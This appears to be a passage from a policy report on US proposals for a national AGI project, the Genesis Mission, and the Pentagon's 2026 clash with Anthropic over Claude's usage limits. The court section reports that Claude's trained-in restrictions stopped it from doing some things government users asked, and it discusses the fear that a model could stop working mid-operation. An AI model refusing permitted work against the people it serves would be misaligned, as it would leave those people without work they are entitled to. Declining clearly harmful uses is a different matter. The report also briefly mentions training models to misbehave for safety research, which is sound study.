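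That last answer conflicts with his plan for keeping the consortium alive. He wants it to spend money in states that would host data centres, districts with defence factories, and universities across the country, so that their representatives defend it in Congress. Such a programme would probably survive this way, but so do programmes that have stopped being useful. A member of Congress with a new data centre at home would find it hard to vote against the consortium after five years, whatever the audits found.

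Pham also makes the wartime economy sound more voluntary than it was. He writes that President Roosevelt did not nationalize Detroit's factories, and that the War Production Board relied on contracts and put business executives in charge. But Roosevelt sent soldiers to take over a California aircraft plant during a strike in 1941, and the board banned the production of civilian cars in 1942. Companies kept their owners and managers, but they signed their contracts knowing that the government could compel them. In a partnership modelled on those years, the government would have the same powers, and a free-market conservative would want to know when officials could use them.

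Laye uses a more recent model, Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's vaccine programme, which paid several companies at once and ordered doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. He wants the government to do something similar for "AIR-10", an AI researcher that could make ten years of AI progress in one year. Officials would set the definitions and tests, fund a few ambitious projects, coordinate computing power, and protect the labs from foreign spies. They would also "manage achievements and public disclosures", which would give them some influence over what a lab may announce, and so more control than the word "partnership" suggests.

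He rejects a Manhattan Project based on a workshop in which six forecasters and five policy experts discussed the government's future role. He says it "confirmed" that such a project was not feasible. Eleven people's opinions cannot confirm that, and predicting that the government won't attempt a project is different from showing that it couldn't. His better argument is that the leading researchers already work for a handful of private labs, most of which trace their origins to OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

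Laye was also "certain" that a well-coordinated programme would reach AIR-10 within a year. The vaccine programme gives little support for this, because scientists had already studied the new type of vaccine for decades and regulators knew how to run a trial to test whether it worked. Nobody knows what ten years of ordinary AI progress would produce, so it would be hard to tell whether a machine had matched that in one year.

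### Samuel Hammond's two positions

Samuel Hammond called for a Manhattan Project in May 2023, eighteen months before the commission did, and his first concern was safety. He described the plan in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He is now chief economist at the foundation, a think tank close to the tech right. He wanted the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind "compelled to cooperate" in a joint venture overseen by officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency.

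The venture would sort work on AI into three levels of risk, as biologists do with dangerous germs. Companies could freely continue to build products, such as customer-service chatbots, on existing models. To build a model slightly more powerful than GPT-4, the newest at the time, they would have to tell the government in confidence, accept outside testing and keep the weights private. The largest training runs could take place only in government-owned data centres with no connection to outside networks. Companies would do the work there, much as DuPont ran a government plant at Hanford.

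Hammond accepted that most proposals for "a Manhattan Project for X" are clichés, but he used the comparison because he opposed a pause in AI research and wanted to master the technology by building it. He reasoned that companies train models they expect to sell, so they leave many dangerous possibilities unexplored. The government could pay for models too expensive to be commercial and learn what they could do years before anyone sold one. Researchers might even deliberately train some to behave badly. If the results were frightening enough, they would provide solid grounds for "shutting it all down", an option the commission's plan did not include.

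Some of his assumptions no longer hold. GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million to train, and he thought several billion dollars would put the government well ahead of the market. Anthropic alone now spends more than that on computing in half a year, so the government would need a much larger budget to get ahead of the companies. He also cited forecasters on the website Metaculus who expected a weak form of AGI in 2026. By July 2026, their estimate had moved to August 2028.

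In a mid-2025 podcast interview, the Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*, the hosts said Hammond had called for a Manhattan Project for AI. He replied that his proposal had been for AI safety. He said he had been critical of the idea that the government should build AI at "some secret black site". He thought this would be very dangerous and also slow, because companies would move much faster than the Pentagon. The commission had neither proposed nor ruled out a secret site, so his criticism applies to one version of its programme.

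The correction is only partly convincing. His 2023 plan also included top-secret government data centres for the most powerful models, and he wanted the government to spend heavily on building them. Unlike at the site he later criticised, companies would have done the work under civilian supervision, but he still trusted the government with much more in 2023 than he did two years later.

Hammond still saw a role for the state. He describes himself as a former "hardcore libertarian" who concluded from history that strong states had helped to create property rights and the rule of law. In the interview he called for stricter safety rules for the labs that build AGI and a mass repeal of older rules in most other industries. He thought laws on health care, finance and education would delay the use of AI far more than laws about AI itself. To stay ahead of China, he wanted faster energy permits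 and controls on the export of advanced chips, neither of which requires a national laboratory.

He also doubted that the goal made sense. Companies want AI that can do office work, he said, but there is no great demand for a single system that is far better than people in every way. A supporter of the commission could reply that if companies will not order such a system, the government must. That reply works only if the country needs one for its defence, which brings the argument back to the third step of the exception.

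### Who wanted the state to build it?

The table sorts the proposals by what the government would do, whatever name their supporters used.

| Proposal | The government's part | Who builds the models | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special Competitive Studies Project, January 2025 | Pays for several AGI programmes that answer to the president | Programmes under government direction | State-run |
| Hammond, 2023 | Owns the most secure data centres and compels companies to take part | Companies under official oversight | Partnership with compulsion |
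| Pham's consortium | Shares the cost of research and speeds up permits and power | Companies | Partnership |
| Laye, July 2025 | Sets targets, coordinates computing and protects the labs | Companies, with a few public projects | Partnership |
| Draft order, July 2024 | Funds military technology and cuts regulation | Not specified, but defence companies stood to gain | Military programmes |
| Wright, 2025 | Expands the power supply and opens the national laboratories to AI companies | Companies | Urgency |

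The clearest case for a state-run project came from an organisation that is not conservative, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Founded by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, it describes itself as bipartisan. In a memo, it asked Trump to "organize to win" with several "Manhattan-like programs" at once. One, led by a general, would build a computing cluster on a military base, where rapid permitting and military engineering would speed up construction. A new infrastructure bank could lend to AI projects or buy shares in them, a form of soft nationalization. The organisation also asked the White House to settle "the nationalization issue" but did not say how.

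Two months later, Schmidt co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would invite sabotage. The memo had itself called for plans to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" a rival's AGI if the rival turned it into a weapon, and Chinese officials could make the same plans against a computing cluster outside Washington.

Michael Kuiken, who proposed the AGI recommendation to the commission, was a Democratic appointee. Jacob Helberg promoted it from the right, but the text he defended left ownership open. So among these proposals, conservatives who supported a national project mostly wanted to win the race to AGI, with private companies doing the work. Hammond's 2023 plan went furthest towards state control, and he later moved away from it.

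Comparing the project to Operation Warp Speed instead is also confusing. Laye preferred Warp Speed to a Manhattan Project as a model because it left the work to companies, while the Special Competitive Studies Project cited it as a precedent for putting a general in charge. Both uses had a basis in fact, since private companies made the vaccines and an Army general ran the logistics.

The supporters also disagreed about what the project was for. *How Trump can make AI safe*, a commentary in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, urged Trump to start a Manhattan Project to keep AI under human control, arguing that nobody yet knows how. Such a programme might have to slow down when its tests went badly, whereas Wright wanted the laboratories to work "at high speed".

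Some conservatives who want America to lead in AI may not want superintelligence. Hammond recalled a 2024 event where an interviewer told Kevin Roberts, president of the Heritage Foundation, that superintelligence might bring 10% annual economic growth but also lead humanity towards a "post-human" future. By Hammond's account, Roberts said he was all for the growth but, as a Christian conservative, did not want to become post-human.

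## Is the Genesis Mission a Manhattan Project for AGI?

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025, a year after the commission asked Congress for a race to AGI. The programme uses AI to speed up scientific research, mostly through federal laboratories, university grants and companies that have volunteered to help. Trump's order called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but it does not mention AGI or give the government control over any AI company, so Genesis is not a national project to build AGI.

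### What Trump ordered

In *Executive Order 14363* (2025), Trump told the energy secretary to build an "American Science and Security Platform". It would combine supercomputers, decades of government scientific data, AI models for particular sciences, and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves). The agents would test hypotheses and help run automated laboratories.

Trump's call for "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization" could in principle include developing AGI, but the instructions that follow concern models for single fields, such as nuclear fusion or biotechnology. Darío Gil, who directs the programme, has complained that people overlook this. In FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*, he described the programme as "AI for something — for science, for engineering".

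The programme's best-known target comes from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), which promised to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". The order does not include this target, and neither document explains how to measure it. If officials counted published papers, AI could double the number without anyone learning much. Gil told a House committee that December that his staff were still choosing their measures, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*.

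Two officials share the leadership. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, carries out the programme within his department and gave the daily work to Gil, his under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. Unlike General Groves, who could order a plant built and expect the Army to build it, Kratsios works through a council of agencies that keep their own budgets and legal powers.

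The order also required Wright to write standard agreements for working with companies, and rules on who owns, licenses and sells what the partners invent, but it did not set those terms itself. Suppose Larkspur, the hypothetical lab, lends its model to a national laboratory, and the model finds a better battery material in federal data. Under an ordinary cooperative research agreement, Larkspur could usually get at least an option to license an invention by the laboratory's staff, and the government could use the invention for its own purposes. An invention that came mainly from an AI system raises harder questions, which Trump left to Wright, though Larkspur would keep its model in either case.

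Trump could not provide any money, because only Congress can do that. The order uses the phrase "subject to available appropriations", or a close variant, seven times to qualify its instructions.

### How the platform is meant to work

Department of Energy slides from March 2026 describe two main civilian parts of the Genesis Mission. The American Science Cloud links the laboratories' supercomputers and data stores with commercial cloud services. The Transformational AI Models Consortium prepares data and writes software that many research teams can reuse. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, funds its own teams.

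A scientist signs in once, through her own institution, and gets access to all of this. She can choose a model from a "Model Access Gateway", which includes the latest commercial ones, without waiting for anyone to negotiate a purchase. In FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026), Oak Ridge's computing chief, Gina Tourassi, called the single sign-on both a technical and an administrative hurdle. Much of the platform's practical value may come from removing small obstacles like separate logins and purchase negotiations.

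The more ambitious idea is for software to run computations and experiments in a loop. Gil told the House committee that some laboratories already had software that could take a scientist's question, book time on a supercomputer, analyse the result, start an experiment and use the findings to continue.

Rare-earth metals show how the loop might work on one of the programme's official challenges, securing America's supply of critical minerals. They are so chemically similar that separating them is slow and expensive. A project called AXIS, led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, aims to separate them using electricity. The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* includes Oak Ridge's account of the method.

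1. **Data.** Chemists can write a molecule as a string of letters and symbols, so a language model can learn from a large collection of them much as ChatGPT learns from text.
2. **Model.** The trained model proposes new molecules that should grip one particular rare earth and let go when the operator switches the current.
3. **Experiment.** Scientists test the predictions in the laboratory and use beams of neutrons to study what the molecules actually do.

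The failures are useful too, because the team can add them to the data and retrain the model. AXIS won its large award only in October 2026, so it is too early to judge the results. Even a molecule that works in a beaker would have to survive thousands of cycles in dirty liquid from real ore and sell at a price a mining company would pay.

AXIS also shows why success at Genesis would not amount to AGI. A model that proposes excellent molecules may be unable to answer an email, and adding a second model for power grids and a third for fusion does not make a system that can do everything. The general-purpose models on the platform come mostly from companies, which would build them without Genesis.

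Two parts of the programme come somewhat closer to AGI research. One team in the models consortium is called "AI Self Improvement", though the department describes the teams' work as making reusable components for science projects. In August 2026 the department asked researchers and companies for advice on an initiative to build open-weight models, as Bennet (2026) reported in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*. Publishing the weights would give China access to them, which would make little sense if the government were racing to acquire AGI first.

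The department's recent vocabulary makes the programme sound closer to AGI than it is. The department now describes an "SI-driven discovery system" on its web page about *The Genesis Mission Platform*, and it promised discoveries "with Super Intelligence" in its October announcements. These terms reflect a change in the official name for AI, not in the programme's goal.

### How much of the money is new?

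The largest figures for Genesis combine money that Congress had already given, money that it might give later, and donated computer time.

| Amount | Purpose or source | How new it is |
|---|---|---|
| $320 million, December 2025 | Building the platform and related work | Mostly from the department's existing budgets |
| $293 million, March 2026 | Grants to research teams | Mostly from the department's existing budgets |
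| $1.2 billion, requested in April 2026 | A new AI and quantum office | Would have been new, but both chambers of Congress rejected it |
| More than $5 billion, July 2026 | Commitments from more than 15 agencies | Unclear, and partly dependent on later budgets |
| $2.5 billion, by November 2026 | Companies and other partners | New to the government, but largely in kind |

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a science and innovation policy think tank, traced the first two sums to their sources. Most of the money was in the department's regular annual budget, including funds for work already under way. Some came from the July 2025 budget law, which provided $115 million for the NNSA as well as the $150 million for civilian research described earlier. That $265 million was new, but Congress approved it four months before Genesis existed.

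The $5 billion is harder to assess because the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes what agencies will contribute without giving an amount for any of them. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports some figures that officials gave at the launch. The Pentagon expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion the next year. The National Science Foundation announced more than $400 million for 20 test beds and $100 million for preparing data. These figures add up to about $2 billion, but most of that is the Pentagon's expected spending in the second year, and Congress had not yet passed that year's budget.

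Some contributions are existing work under a new heading. NIST, the federal standards agency, is carrying out two of its efforts through centres it runs with the nonprofit MITRE. NASA was still "exploring" how its data and expertise could help. The $5 billion is therefore not the price of a new programme. The commitments may still be useful, since a cancer researcher, for example, might benefit greatly from data that another agency had not shared.

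Partners' support grew from more than $800 million in July, according to the Department of Energy (2026), to $2.5 billion in November. It includes some direct funding, along with computing credits, access to models, and staff expertise. The value of the noncash support depends on who prices it. If Larkspur gives away $100 million of access at its published prices, providing it might cost Larkspur only $40 million, and the department cannot use that access to pay a chemist. The gift may also win Larkspur future customers.

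The White House requested $1.2 billion for the new office but also proposed cutting the department's Office of Science by 13%, to $7.1 billion, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* (2026). That cut of roughly $1.1 billion would nearly offset the funding for the new office. The Office of Science runs ten of the national laboratories that Genesis relies on.

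Both chambers turned down the request for the office. A Senate draft in November 2026 included at most $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three offices, FedScoop reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. "We are limited by funding," Gil told FedScoop. The department was running on temporary funding at the previous year's level, due to expire on 11 December. Chuck Fleischmann, whose House district includes Oak Ridge, had said in October that he expected the full bill to pass by then, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*.

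Even taken at face value, the agencies' and partners' commitments total only $7.5 billion. The four largest American spenders on data centres planned to spend that much about every four days in 2026.

### What the programme delivered in its first year

The department met the early deadlines in Trump's order more or less on time. Trump asked for at least 20 scientific challenges, and in February 2026 officials published 26. They wanted AI to help build nuclear plants at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). Other challenges included predicting water supplies and digitizing eighty years of nuclear records.

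In the same month the department set up the Genesis Mission Consortium, a membership body that matches partners with projects and runs working groups. RTI International, an outside research organisation, administers it, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026). By November it had about 70 members.

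The call for research teams drew over 5,000 submissions, according to *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* (2026). In July the department chose 278. Universities lead 168 of them, federal laboratories lead 87, and companies lead only 19, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. Most are nine-month trials worth $500,000 to $750,000, and teams can then compete for larger awards. The biggest exception is a three-year, $60 million nuclear energy project.

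The most important deadline was 21 August 2026, 270 days after the executive order. By then Wright was to "seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability" of the platform on at least one challenge. Two events might count as that demonstration.

The NNSA announced the first on 24 June. Scientists had used AI and two supercomputers to design Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle, which they made partly by 3D printing and dropped twice from 32,000 feet over Utah in May (NNSA, 2026). The agency called this the "first tangible demonstration of the platform". The flights succeeded, but both supercomputers were older than Genesis, and the laboratories could probably have combined them with 3D printing without a presidential order. The agency also claimed that its method was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing, but it did not name the vehicle it used for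 comparison or estimate how much of the saving came from AI.

The second was a demonstration of the platform at a summit in Washington on 22 July. FedScoop reported that after several delays the audience saw a recorded video, which disappointed some of them. The video showed how researchers would sign in and choose a model. By the following month, GovCIO was describing the launch of the American Science Cloud as central to the programme's expansion.

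Together these probably satisfy the order, which required only an attempt at a first version. But the department does not seem to have announced that it met the requirement, or said for which challenge, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the platform worked in August.

The first annual report was due on 24 November 2026 and was supposed to cover the platform's condition, measurable scientific advances and the results of partnerships. No public copy seems to have appeared by early December, but Wright may have sent it privately to the president, which is all the order requires. Gil published an anniversary letter to colleagues with figures on teams and partners, but these measure activity rather than the scientific advances the report was also supposed to cover.

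In October, the White House promised more in *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026). *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) describes the energy department's share, which was modest by the standard of that title. The department gave $159 million to 12 larger projects, including AXIS, and $96 million to 67 early-career scientists. It also launched a graduate fellowship and an effort to build quantum computers that can correct their own errors.

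The grants to young scientists come from a programme that has run since 2010, and a quantum computer of that kind was already among the challenges announced in July. The fellowship is new and could cost up to $100 million, but only $20 million is planned for fiscal 2027 and the rest depends on Congress, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE picks 67 early career scientists for $96M in awards* (2026). The 12 projects are the most substantial addition, averaging $13 million each. Only $43 million of the original $293 million remained in July, so the department had either found more money or counted money it expected to receive later.

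### A popular programme that is hard to pay for

Genesis divided the right less than the idea of an AGI project did. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, a memo for members, summarised the order without using the Manhattan comparison. It listed Trump's repeal of Biden's AI rules and his plan to speed up AI development as background, which makes Genesis look like another part of the deregulatory agenda. RedState (2026), a conservative news site, praised Genesis and the Artemis II flight around the Moon as signs that America was recovering its scientific edge.

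Genesis enjoys this goodwill because hawks like a programme aimed at beating China, and free-market conservatives have no seizure or compulsory order to oppose. The energy department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, said in April that "some real fiscal hawks" in Congress supported it. But members of Congress can express support without committing to anything, and few wanted the new office enough to fund it. Enthusiasts for a national project mainly complained that Genesis does too little with private labs, as Benson Pham argued when he proposed his AGI consortium.

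IFP made a more practical criticism in July 2026. It pointed out that "the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26", and that officials had drawn most of the 26 goals from projects already under way at the laboratories. It wanted the department to choose a few results that ordinary people would notice, such as a specific cut in electricity prices, and let Congress judge the programme by them. IFP also asked officials to decide whether Genesis was mainly meant to achieve the 26 goals or to build a platform for all scientists.

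The criticism is a fair reply to the Manhattan comparison, but it is less decisive against Genesis itself, because a shared tool becomes more valuable when more people use it. If the platform is the real product, 26 challenges are a reasonable way to test it. The department should then judge the platform by how many scientists use it and what they achieve, though it will have trouble comparing a platform with features like single sign-on to the atomic bomb.

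IFP recognised that politics makes it hard to choose among the challenges. Each laboratory works on different ones, and dropping some would eliminate jobs in some states. Within weeks of IFP's advice, the White House expanded the list from 26 challenges to 33.

Joel Thayer, who advises the America First Policy Institute, the think tank linked to the 2024 draft order, wanted Genesis to have a single goal. Writing in Townhall in November 2026, he urged Trump to aim it at curing cancer before the end of his term. He argued that computing power may now limit medical discovery more than ideas do, and that companies have pledged a great deal of it to Genesis. He also proposed that AI companies promise to devote at least 75% of their computing power to serving users, which would leave less for building AI that improves itself.

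This is a shrewd way to win public support, because everyone understands the goal and it directs AI away from the race that worries many voters. It is much weaker as a scientific plan. Cancer is hundreds of diseases, so curing it is not a single deliverable as the bomb was. Human trials of a new drug usually take longer than the time left in Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Computers can shorten those trials only a little, because doctors must wait to see what happens to patients. Thayer mentions that Richard Nixon and Joe Biden made similar promises and failed. A narrower aim, such as better treatments for one or two childhood cancers, would suit Genesis better, and childhood cancer is already on its list.

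### Compared with the commission's proposal

| | The commission, 2024 | The Genesis Mission, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Acquire AGI before China does | Double the productivity of American science in ten years |
| Money | Multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, amount unspecified | Mostly existing agency budgets, renewed yearly, plus help from companies |
| Control | Top-priority orders for AI supplies; ownership of the model left open | Voluntary agreements; companies keep their models |
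| Secrecy | Unspecified | Some models public, others classified |

The Genesis Mission and a Manhattan Project for AGI have such different goals that one could succeed completely while the other failed. For example, cheap fusion power would be a major success for Genesis but would not bring AGI any closer, except perhaps by supplying electricity.

The commission wanted the government to pay AI companies enough to build something they could not otherwise afford, whereas under Genesis the companies lend the government models and computing power they already have. This arrangement makes sense for science, since private companies now have more chips than the laboratories do, but it would be a strange way to run a Manhattan Project. Even if the agencies spent their entire $5 billion in one year, that would be about 4% of what the United States would spend if it matched the wartime project's peak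 share of the economy.

The commission's plan offered more control over companies than the Genesis order because it included a DX rating. The order creates no such power, and nothing in it lets officials compel a company to take part. In December 2025, 24 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed memorandums of understanding, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*. Such memorandums usually state intentions and aren't binding. Officials could also do without a company. By March, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, its name had gone from the programme's list of partners and the Energy Department was reviewing the company's contracts.

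Genesis most resembles the original Manhattan Project in its secrecy and its work at the weapons laboratories. It includes work on nuclear materials and weapon components at some of the sites that built the first bombs, and Gil has said that officials will classify some of its models. The civilian side is far more open, and Trump told Kratsios to look for international scientific partners.

Genesis could still help a later AGI project. It has brought the 17 national laboratories into one programme, given their scientists practice with commercial models and begun to vet outside users. But a president who wanted to build AGI would also need the leading researchers, a much larger supply of chips and a legal means of getting both. The administration has asked for more hardware in its defence budget for fiscal 2027, which requests $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to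 MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is nearly forty times what it sought for the energy department's new office.

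## How far did the government move towards control in 2026?

During 2026 the Trump administration threatened to compel one frontier lab, talked about taking shares in several, and persuaded six technology companies to sign voluntary promises. Its harshest action was to bar Anthropic's models from defence work, which is close to the opposite of taking the company over. By early December it had not taken control of any of these companies.

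### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to the legal-analysis site Lawfare, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use", which meant suppliers could not set their own exclusions.

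Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on Tuesday 24 February and gave him until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, and to invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) to use Claude without the company's agreement. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, objected that the threats conflict, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that the military cannot do without it. The Pentagon could have answered that Claude was valuable on its terms and dangerous on Anthropic's, but it could hardly have carried out both threats at once.

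Amodei refused because he considered current models too unreliable to choose targets without a person, and he worried that "any lawful use" permitted more surveillance than it seemed to. American agencies can lawfully buy some commercial records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and an AI system could combine millions of them into profiles.

The administration's first reason for insisting was that the law and the chain of command should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later welcomed a court ruling against Anthropic by writing that companies would not be able to "insert their opinions in the chain of command", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Its second reason was the fear that a weapon or planning system built on Claude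 might stop working during an operation because of a limit Anthropic had trained into it.

If the military doubts that Claude will follow orders reliably, it has a good reason to buy from another company, but it would gain little by forcing Claude's reluctant makers to supply it.

By Friday the administration had apparently reached the same conclusion. It dropped the DPA threat, Lawfare reported, and announced the supply-chain designation and a government-wide ban. Hegseth also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. That would have been far more dangerous to Anthropic than losing the Pentagon as a customer, because Amazon and Google sell to the military and also supply Anthropic with computing power.

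The formal decision of 3 March was much narrower. According to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude and told its contractors not to use Anthropic on defence work, but they could still use Claude for other customers.

### Two laws and two verdicts

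Hegseth based the designation on two laws that let officials keep risky suppliers out of government systems, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

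The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. It was considering the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt its use. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority pointed out that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation that was already under way.

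The judges saw no reason to doubt that Anthropic meant well. They held that motive was irrelevant under the 2018 act, though they had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusion that it matters under the other law. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by Steptoe, a law firm that advises companies on dealing with the government, explains that this difference between the laws is how two courts could reach opposite results on the same facts. The appeals court also accepted the Pentagon's claim that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about regulation.

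The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought that Congress had written the act to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, and had not meant it for an American company that openly builds limits into its product. She warned that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat to national security. Every frontier lab, not only Anthropic, trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reasoning the Pentagon could probably designate any of them if it objected strongly enough to a refusal.

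Republican presidents nominated all three judges. Conservative groups also filed briefs on both sides. The Foundation for American Innovation, where Samuel Hammond works, supported Anthropic, while Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute supported the government.

In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because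 it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, though, and as of early December the court seems not to have decided.

Anthropic easily survived the designation. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it but noted evidence that the company had gained financially from standing firm. In November, investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. The Pentagon never obtained Claude on its own terms, but OpenAI signed a contract with it for classified work on the day of the deadline.

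Larkspur, the hypothetical lab, might have fared worse. If the Pentagon and its contractors provided 60% of its revenue, the same designation could force it to accept the military's terms or close. The episode still counts as purchasing on the range of state control described earlier, because the government only decided what to buy and what its contractors could use when working for it. But purchasing can give officials a great deal of control over a company that depends on their business.

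### What could the Defense Production Act make a lab do?

Hegseth never used the DPA, so no court has ruled on how far its authority over AI labs extends. The day after the ultimatum, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the answer depends on what the government demands, and that the act's ambiguities could help either side. He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

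The act most clearly covers an order for a product a lab already sells. If the Pentagon wants Larkspur's existing model on Larkspur's usual terms, it can go ahead of other customers, much as a buyer with a DX rating can when ordering chips.

An order for the same model without its limits on use is harder to justify legally. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier turn down a priority order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, and Larkspur would say that a ban on mass surveillance is one of those terms. The government could reply that it can change its own rules, or that Larkspur has relaxed its terms for other customers. The act itself lets the president allocate goods and services on the conditions he thinks necessary for defence. A judge who usually defers to the president on security might accept that power as grounds for the order.

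Forcing Larkspur to retrain the model is the least likely to succeed. Under the same rules, a supplier need not provide an item it does not supply, and a version of the model without its safety limits would be a new product. Larkspur would probably also argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about what the model will say, and that a president needs clear authorization from Congress to claim so much power over an industry. The government's best precedent is from March 2020, when Trump used the act to order General Motors to make ventilators. But General Motors was already preparing to make them, so no court tested the order.

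Compulsion might also fail in practice. The priority power does not cover employment contracts, so the government could order a company to do the work but not make its researchers stay. If twenty of the people who understood the model's training resigned, the Pentagon might receive a worse model even if it won its case.

Hastings-Woodhouse raised the reading with the largest consequences, in which a president leaves private labs without enough chips to train frontier models. The president could do this with priority orders, but only for chips that the project had the money to buy. Or he could use the power to "allocate materials, services, and facilities", which might let him direct a cloud company to reserve capacity for the project.

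Suppose Larkspur has rented 100,000 chips for a 100-day training run, and the government allocates 70,000 of them to the national project. With the remaining 30,000, the run would take about 333 days, and Larkspur's model would probably be out of date before it was finished. Larkspur could still serve its customers and pay its shareholders, but the government would have stopped it from being a frontier lab without buying any shares in it or writing any rules about AI.

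Before using the act to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that he cannot meet defence needs otherwise without seriously disrupting that market. AI chips might well meet these conditions during a war over Taiwan. In peacetime, a president would find it harder to justify these findings if he had created the shortage by starting a project, although courts rarely second-guess them. Nobody in the administration seems to have proposed this use of the act in 2026.

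Hegseth's threat drew political criticism even though he did not carry it out. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Congress had not passed the act to give him and Trump "tools to extort American companies", and that using it this way would shatter its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Future presidents need that support because Congress has to renew the act's main powers periodically.

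### Trump's talk of a public stake

On 5 June Trump told reporters that he had spoken to AI executives about a "partnership" with the government that could make the American public "rich". Four people familiar with the matter told the Washington Examiner that his remarks surprised some of the leading AI companies (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already proposed something similar in a 2021 essay. He suggested taxing large companies at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, and using the fund to pay every adult citizen. The 5% stake he reportedly discussed in July 2026 was a smaller, one-off version of the same idea. Altman argues that if AI takes over much of the work people do for wages, they will need to own some of the AI to share in the gains.

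The administration's reasoning came partly from its 10% stake in Intel, acquired by converting about $8.9 billion of federal support for chipmaking into shares. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that taxpayers should get shares for money the previous administration had planned to give away. The government could profit from the stake but gained very little control over Intel, because it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

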